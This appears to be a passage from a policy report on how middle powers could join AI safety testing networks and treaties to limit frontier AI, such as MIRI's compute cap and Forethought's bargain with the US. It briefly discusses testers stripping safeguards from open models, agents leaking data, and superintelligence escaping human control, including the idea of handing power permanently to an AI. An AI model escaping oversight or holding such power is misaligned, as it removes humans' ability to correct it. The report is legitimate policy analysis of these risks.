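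Joining WAICO might let Singapore take its methods to a Chinese-led forum and offer Moonshot as a starting point for common technical standards. But Singapore's partners in NAAIMES might then become more careful about what they share with it, especially tests that reveal how to misuse a model. Canada's advice to withhold such material would help, because institutes could still share their methods. Singapore would then help the two groups share ordinary safety tests, but perhaps not the ones that governments worry about most.

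South Korea has been a good partner for Singapore but has not brought in China. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data during routine office work. Most earlier research had studied deliberate attacks, whereas this test gave the agents harmless requests. The test shows that two middle powers can do useful work without waiting for the United States or the United Kingdom to organise it.

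India has much more influence as a convener than as a tester. It hosted the February 2026 AI summit, where both great powers signed a non-binding declaration and NAAIMES members continued their discussions. India set up its own AI safety institute in 2025 but has not joined NAAIMES. Tran credits India with changing what governments talk about. That may help bring both powers into talks, but it does not help them agree on which test to use.

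### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest case of China and the United States taking part in a shared assessment of AI risks came from Britain, a close American ally. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, including China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have nominated members of its advisory panel, as have the EU, the United Nations and the OECD.

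A country can nominate an expert without endorsing the findings. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what the report says, and it makes no policy recommendations. The United States and China both nominated panel members for the January 2025 edition. The United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026, while China remained involved.

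The report evaluates published research and runs no tests, but it could still help testers by giving them a common account of which dangers are well supported by evidence. Its history also counts against the idea that only a state between the blocs can bring the two powers together. China was willing to work through a British secretariat, while the United States left a project run by its own allies. Washington's and Beijing's willingness to take part seems to have mattered more than the host's neutrality.

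### Who may test which models

Most middle powers can test Chinese models more thoroughly than the leading American ones. Many Chinese models are open, so a laboratory with enough computing power can examine a model's internal workings, repeat a test as often as it likes, and try removing the safeguards, as a criminal might.

The best American models are mostly closed. Anyone who pays can query them after release, within limits the company sets, but testers usually need a special agreement to see a model before release or without its safeguards. In late 2024, British and American institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release because the companies had agreed to it. None of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied had access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed model. The projects' evidence therefore came too late to affect decisions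 about release.

The US government can also cut off this access at short notice, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. An institute in Seoul or Singapore could therefore lose access even if it has a good agreement with an American company.

The network has mostly avoided the problem by testing open models. The three models it has named came from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral. Using open models was sensible for experiments with testing methods, since every institute could use exactly the same file, but it is poor preparation for judging a dangerous new system that its developer keeps closed.

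Unequal access can also bias the evidence. If institutes can inspect the internals of Chinese models but only prompt American ones, they will tend to find more faults in the Chinese models. Beijing might call the comparison unfair, and American companies might cite it in their marketing. But a buyer may reasonably prefer a model whose faults many testers have documented to one that few outsiders have examined.

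A hedging state could already help with shared testing by using open models, which anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published a test of DeepSeek's models that found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Beijing had little reason to accept that finding, because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Without needing anyone's permission, Singapore could repeat the test on Chinese and American open models, publish its code and invite institutes from both countries to check the work. If Chinese and American experts then accepted the results, Singapore would have done what Tran expects of it, at least for open models.

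### Do testing laws give middle powers leverage?

The EU has the best legal means of demanding access. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, and the European Commission can demand access to evaluate it itself. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A developer could avoid these duties by leaving the European market, but that would be expensive.

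The other nineteen jurisdictions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues impose no such duty on developers. Eleven of the twenty have at least one provision in each area the survey covers: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only five have more than one provision in every area. Four in five of the responsible public bodies got their powers before general-purpose AI became a legal category, so they mostly supervise banks, online platforms and other businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build the models.

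The prohibitions have a similar weakness. They restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do. A regulator can enforce a ban on using AI for fraud after the fraud occurs, but it has to test a model beforehand to enforce a ban on models that can design a weapon. Most of these countries have therefore not set a legal limit on capabilities that their testers could check a model against.

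Schwab and colleagues report an objection from the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who doubts that European rules can constrain American developers, because enforcement is politically fragile and the US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic interest. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how businesses and governments use the models. His argument is persuasive for most countries acting alone, but evaluation can also support the approach he recommends. A health ministry can require a safety test before it buys a model, even without power over the developer, if it is willing to buy from someone else.

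Kenya and Nigeria may go further, with draft laws that Schwab and colleagues consider among the most demanding in the survey for AI providers. Kenya's institute already has experience from the joint tests, and a legal right to see the model would let it use that experience without relying on Singapore's platform. Kenya's market alone is probably too small to make an American developer comply, but the developer would find it harder to ignore the same requirement from several African countries.

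The network's results have no known official use. The institutes ran all three exercises mainly to improve testing methods, and in the second and third they did not reveal which scores belonged to which model. A shared testing regime would need at least some members to say in advance what they would do if a model failed.

### One standard or several testers

Critics of wider participation reasonably fear that if every member has to agree, the common standard may include only what nobody objects to. The network's guidance already shows slight signs of this, since it leaves out agents and attacks on safeguards. Another reasonable fear is that institutes may duplicate each other's work and spend scarce money on tests whose results everyone already knows. In the pilot, three institutes used arithmetic problems that they knew were too easy to separate good models from better ones.

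Yet the pilot found Singapore's scoring error because three institutes had duplicated the work. The value of additional testers depends heavily on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three institutes has a 50 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 percent. If all three use the same prompts and automated grader, they share blind spots, and the probability may stay close to 50 percent.

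Independent testers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a safe model 10 percent of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 27 percent of the time. If governments acted only when at least two institutes agreed, false alarms would fall to about 3 percent, but the chance of catching the flaw would fall back to 50 percent. Governments would do better to treat any single alarm as a reason for the institutes to compare their code and the model's answers, as they did in the pilot.

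The network could therefore standardise how institutes score and report a test, but let them vary how they question the model. This is close to its own guidance, which calls for the same scoring for every model but accepts that testers may need different prompts to bring out a model's best performance. The agent test worked in much the same way, with Singapore running a common core and France and South Korea contributing variations.

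A hedging state can add to this variety even if neither great power trusts its judgment. Its testers speak other languages, face other kinds of fraud and may have looked closely at Chinese models that American allies seldom use. Standards are more likely to fall when institutes have to accept each other's certificates, because a developer could then go to the most lenient institute. NAAIMES has no such rule. If it adopts one, it should accept foreign institutes' warnings more readily than their approvals.

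## Could middle powers bring about, join or block an agreement to limit frontier AI?

Middle powers probably can't bring about an agreement to limit frontier AI against the wishes of the United States and China, and few of them could block one that both countries wanted. They would matter most if the two had agreed in principle but still had to settle who else must join, who inspects and what a country would lose by leaving. Joint testing can show that a model is dangerous, but stopping developers from building a more dangerous one would require a limit.

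Most proposals for a limit aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their supporters fear that such a system would escape human control and could kill everyone. Governments that doubt this might still want a limit because they worry about cyberattacks, mass unemployment or war between great powers.

### A coalition against both superpowers

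*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that AI will eventually automate most AI research. The leading country's systems would then improve fastest, so its lead would grow until it could dominate every other state. In this model, the race ends when the leader achieves that dominance, people lose control of the AI, or the country falling behind starts a war while it still can.

A middle power can neither win such a race nor stop it alone, so it may ally with one superpower and hope that its patron wins. The paper calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a ruinous war and then respects its ally's independence. If, for illustration, the chances of these four steps were 60, 70, 80 and 50 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded, the wager would succeed about 17 percent of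 the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5).

On this model, hedging between the two powers would give a state little protection. It reduces the state's risk of backing the loser, but not the risk that the winner loses control of its AI or no longer needs anyone's help.

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers to deter the race together instead. Their proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, with or without a superpower. Members would then apply pressure in steps:

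1. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, they would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation.
3. In an extreme case, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

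Members would set the red lines in advance and act at the same time, so a superpower could not easily single out one of them for retaliation.

The plan is hard to start because every government has a reason to wait. The threshold protects the first signatories from confronting a superpower while they are few, but a country that signs late still takes less risk. The population threshold also depends heavily on states that hedge. The European Union has roughly 18 percent of world output but less than 6 percent of the world's people. Together with India, it would just about meet both thresholds. Without India, the organisers would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Members would have to prepare sanctions against both superpowers at once, which conflicts with a hedging state's aim of staying on good terms with both.

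The proposal's weakest premise is that the coalition's members would stay in it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the proposal's honesty about what would be necessary but calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that greatly rewards defectors. Washington could offer one government continued access to chips and threaten another with tariffs. If leaders in either capital thought superintelligence was only a few years away, they might also accept enormous economic losses to get it first. Supporters reply that the coalition could penalise defectors heavily, and that a government would be hard to buy off if it believed that even the best outcome of the race would end its independence. Few governments have shown that they believe this.

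Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would be the coalition's most valuable members, because they could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding equipment and parts. The delay might last only a few years, until the superpower had built its own supply chain. If these countries stayed out, the coalition could threaten little more than ordinary sanctions.

### Washington and Beijing go first

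*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence may also be reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has reason to attack before that country gets it. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to raise the risk of losing control of AI and to undermine liberal democracy. If they are right, both governments should prefer a limit, as long as each can check that the other is complying.

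Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the text of such a limit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The cap is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations, so an owner whose cluster stayed within that size could not realistically break the ban.

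An Executive Council would run MIRI's proposed agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both would have to consent to every active decision, and either could veto the technical body that tracks chips and monitors their use. The Council could invite other countries to its debates but would not have to give them a vote. According to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run on site. A company in Jakarta would therefore need the consent of both powers to train a medium-sized model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its non-nuclear members a similarly unequal deal, but MIRI's training limits would at least bind the two powers too.

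A hedging state could sign without offending either power, and might object mainly to the loss of sovereignty. The Netherlands could use ASML to bargain for a seat on the Council, because the draft envisages adding states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Dutch government would have much less chance of blocking the agreement, because it would have to defy both Washington and Beijing, whereas defying Washington over chip-making equipment today would please Beijing.

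A hedger could also host the technical body or provide its director, if both powers agreed. But the draft relies heavily on the two powers' own inspectors and intelligence services, so neutral inspectors would be useful but not necessary.

The plan's weakest premise is that both powers want a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not exist, and some experts think it should not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that states invest so much in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. MIRI therefore suggests approaching the agreement in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods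 together before accepting any limits.

### Backing the United States for a price

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, proposes a bargain based on American fears of losing to China. American allies would supply chips, equipment, and diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If Washington refused, Forethought says the allies should be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China instead.

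This plan uses hedging as a threat, which Washington will believe only if the allies have a working relationship with Beijing, but the American demand for exclusivity discourages such relationships. Each ally could bargain for itself, so one country's absence would not ruin the plan, and an ally that controls a chokepoint would get the best terms. But an American ally with a financial stake in American AI would be a poor host for neutral inspectors.

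The allies also have to make sure that the United States would keep its promises after winning the race to superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a winner would have no incentive to share power once superintelligence existed. It recommends agreeing to share power while nobody knows who will win, because a state may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them.

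Forethought suggests two ways to enforce the promises. Allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. They could also insist that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries. But American officials could retrain or replace the system. To rule that out, the United States might have to hand military and political power permanently to an AI, which Forethought concedes might "seem insane" to Americans. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would also have reason to object.

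None of this limits frontier AI directly. Forethought proposes that the allies demand a pause if the United States seems on course for total dominance, but it thinks Washington might refuse. By then the allies would have spent years helping American companies develop AI faster. Chatham House similarly warns that junior partners have few options if a superpower's priorities change.

### Preparing at home

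Leicht wants middle powers to stop trying to influence how the United States and China develop AI. He thinks the attempt fails and also does harm. When safety groups announce that they are using foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies, Americans associate AI safety with foreign interference, which makes any treaty harder to get.

Leicht argues that these countries should protect their own people instead. Criminals armed with AI may target rich countries whose governments have not prepared, and Europe could use its rearmament to fund defences. Middle powers also need an economic plan. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the American government can tax the AI companies and redistribute the money, but a country whose workers lose their jobs to an American company has little it can tax.

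In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends that middle powers gain leverage by finding a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht also favours offering data-centre capacity to American AI companies in exchange for access to any model available on the American market. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he suggests making these deals with companies rather than with Washington, so that the companies have a reason to resist cutting off access.

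The June 2026 cut-off gives some reason to doubt that they could. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep serving its foreign customers, but it still complied. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, warns that closer integration with American AI companies would only deepen Europe's capture.

Winter-Levy is less committed to one strategy, because the best choice depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the size of the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Together these produce four scenarios:

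| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few developers build systems that nobody else can easily copy, and the United States has the incentive and the means to restrict access to them. Supply-chain leverage would be especially valuable in this scenario, but it takes a long time to build. Taiwan has such leverage because it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

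How much an agreement would depend on middle powers also varies by scenario. If only a few developers can build frontier systems, an agreement has to bind only their governments and perhaps the main equipment suppliers. If the frontier premium is small, many more countries could build dangerous systems, and a hedging country's refusal to join would weaken the agreement more.

National preparedness needs no international agreement, so middle powers that hedge cannot defeat it. Its weakest premise is that countries can protect themselves from AI systems whose development they do not influence. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may have better AI before the defences are ready. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a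 US-China AI arms race?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Leicht's. It argues that middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere must build the international safety frameworks themselves because the superpowers have chosen rivalry over cooperation on safety. Leicht does not entirely rule this out, since he thinks middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became stronger.

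| Plan | Weakest premise | If one hedger stays out | Do chokepoints give a veto? | Could a hedger host verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power coalition | Members hold together under pressure | The plan survives, unless the hedger is India or a major chip supplier | Yes, for a few years | Hardly, since members would be threatening both powers |
| US–China agreement | Both powers want a limit | The plan survives, unless the hedger has many chips | No, but they help in bargaining | Yes, if both powers accept it |
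| Support for the US in return for assurances | Washington keeps its promises after winning | The other allies can still bargain | No, but they win better terms | Not credibly to China |
| National preparedness | Defences work without limits on development | It makes no difference | They help to secure access | There is nothing to verify |

### A cap with one well-supplied hedger outside

Suppose the United States, China and almost every other country accept MIRI's cap, but one hedging state with 100,000 H100-equivalents refuses. Washington approved computing power of the same order of magnitude for G42 in a single decision in November 2025. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, the chips would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. In a month they could complete a run a hundred times larger.

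A hedging country could undermine the agreement even if it did not want superintelligence itself. Under the agreement, AI companies in the member states could no longer train large models at home, and some would pay a lot to train them elsewhere. Their demand would raise the price of the hedging country's computing power, just as export controls raise the price of substitute machines.

The possible responses MIRI lists include refusing to sell the hedger chips and manufacturing equipment, banning imports of its AI services and forbidding members' citizens to help with its research. Members could also offer access to supervised computing and share the costs of monitoring if the hedger joined. If it moved towards superintelligence anyway, they could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

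Refusing to sell chips would work well against a country that had few, but not against a hedger that already had 100,000. If a fifth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have 51,200 left after three years. But according to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the remaining chips could do as much as about 1.4 million could at the start. The hedger's capacity would shrink only if algorithmic efficiency improved by less than 25 percent a year.

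The restrictions on research would therefore matter more than the ban on chip sales. They might work, because relatively few people can advance frontier AI and most of them would live in member states. But a few researchers moving to the hedging country could make a large difference. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips need to join.

The United States and China could probably make a hedging middle power join if they really acted together, because it would have no other side to turn to. It would therefore have the most bargaining power before the two signed, when it could still ask for a seat on the Council, exemptions or help with costs. A government that waited to see whether the agreement succeeded would probably get worse terms.

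Mistrust between the great powers could restore some of a hedger's freedom. If American companies owned most of the hedger's data centres, Beijing might suspect that Washington was keeping them in reserve, and might leave the agreement even if no one had broken the cap. The hedger could reduce this danger without joining by admitting inspectors from both powers, much as Sweden and Switzerland satisfied many of CoCom's requests without being members.

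### What exit terms do to a hedger's choice

MIRI's draft makes leaving very hard. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help to neutralise its large chip clusters. After it leaves, the members may still act against it if they think it is building superintelligence. A country with 100,000 chips would therefore lose most of their value by leaving, but would keep them if it had never joined. Strict exit terms protect the members but give a hedging state with many chips a strong reason not to sign.

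In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends looser terms for an agreement among China and the members of NATO. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which countries could safely relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

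Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up and began building, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI. A single capable hedger can therefore weaken an agreement by staying out of it, because its absence gives every member a reason to want a withdrawal clause.

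Easier exit makes joining less risky for the hedger too, because a right to leave with its chips intact would reduce its loss from a wrong choice, much as keeping ties with the rival bloc did in the earlier invented example. But the other members would then know that the hedger could start a forbidden training run almost as soon as its notice expired. Members might solve part of this problem by promising to buy a departing state's chips at a fair price, so that the state would not lose its investment and could not use the chips against them.

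The five-year term gives hedgers another reason to wait. A hedger that expected the agreement to lapse might accept a few years without new chips and prepare for the limits to end. Finke expects AI companies to make similar preparations. A longer term would discourage this, but governments tend to want a way out when their view of AI may change quickly. Powerful states have left treaties that Finke reviewed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice.

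### What governments have actually done

No government has yet accepted an international limit on how powerful an AI model its companies may train. Both great powers and many middle powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 because it required nothing of them. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to state their views. The UN also has a new scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence but can't set limits. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

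Scientists and other public figures used the UN General Assembly in 2025 to call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, and asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. Leicht suspects that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of the call. Its supporters think it could still give governments something to build on after a crisis.

The United States and China have made more progress by talking directly. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This resembles an early stage of MIRI's path. The channel could be useful in an emergency, but the agreement doesn't require either country to change what it builds.

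Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears to extend a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the "minimum guardrails" may be little more than what Bessent described.

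The two presidents still disagreed publicly about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips also remained unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

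| Event in 2026 | What governments said | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | They support secure and trusted AI | Nothing binding |
| UN Global Dialogue, July | They set out their views on AI governance | Nothing binding |
| Washington summit, September | The US and China want to handle AI incidents together | Set up a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Keep humans involved, by Bessent's account |

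No middle power is known to have brokered any of these US–China understandings. This is weak evidence that a broker would not help, because the two governments have so far settled only easy points. They may find a third country more useful if they ever have to agree on inspections.

Company leaders have gone further than governments. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace of development at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Middle powers could have responded by offering to limit training on their own territory or to host inspectors, but none is publicly known to have promised either. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding commitment. It requires developers to test very large models but does not cap their size.

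Several middle powers, including the EU and South Korea, are trying to speed up AI development by building their own capacity. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them do so. Such cooperation could just as easily produce a shared European or Asian AI model as an agreement to limit frontier AI.

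### Is dependence the deeper problem?

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can achieve much together. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A government that relies on Washington for its defence and on American companies for its AI will hesitate to sanction either.

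The distribution of computing power supports him. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. All other countries together had the remaining 10 percent. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but the gap was so wide that it is unlikely to have closed.

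Brookings shares the worry about dependence but thinks middle powers can reduce it together. It recommends binding agreements to buy from each other's technology companies, which would give those companies reliable customers and revenue that banks would lend against. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for gaining more control over AI, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower. These replies are persuasive about commerce, because a country that sells essential parts and has a second source of AI models can negotiate better terms. But that country still can't make Washington or Beijing stop a training run.

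Middle powers' dependence on the United States and China could make an agreement to limit AI easier to reach, because few countries need to sign while those two own about nine-tenths of the computing power. If middle powers build large data centres of their own, they will have a stronger claim to a seat in the negotiations, but also the means to undermine any agreement. Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support European computing centres because the centres might create another competitor in the race. The advocates' concern is reasonable, but without computing power Europe would have little to offer in return for American or Chinese restraint.
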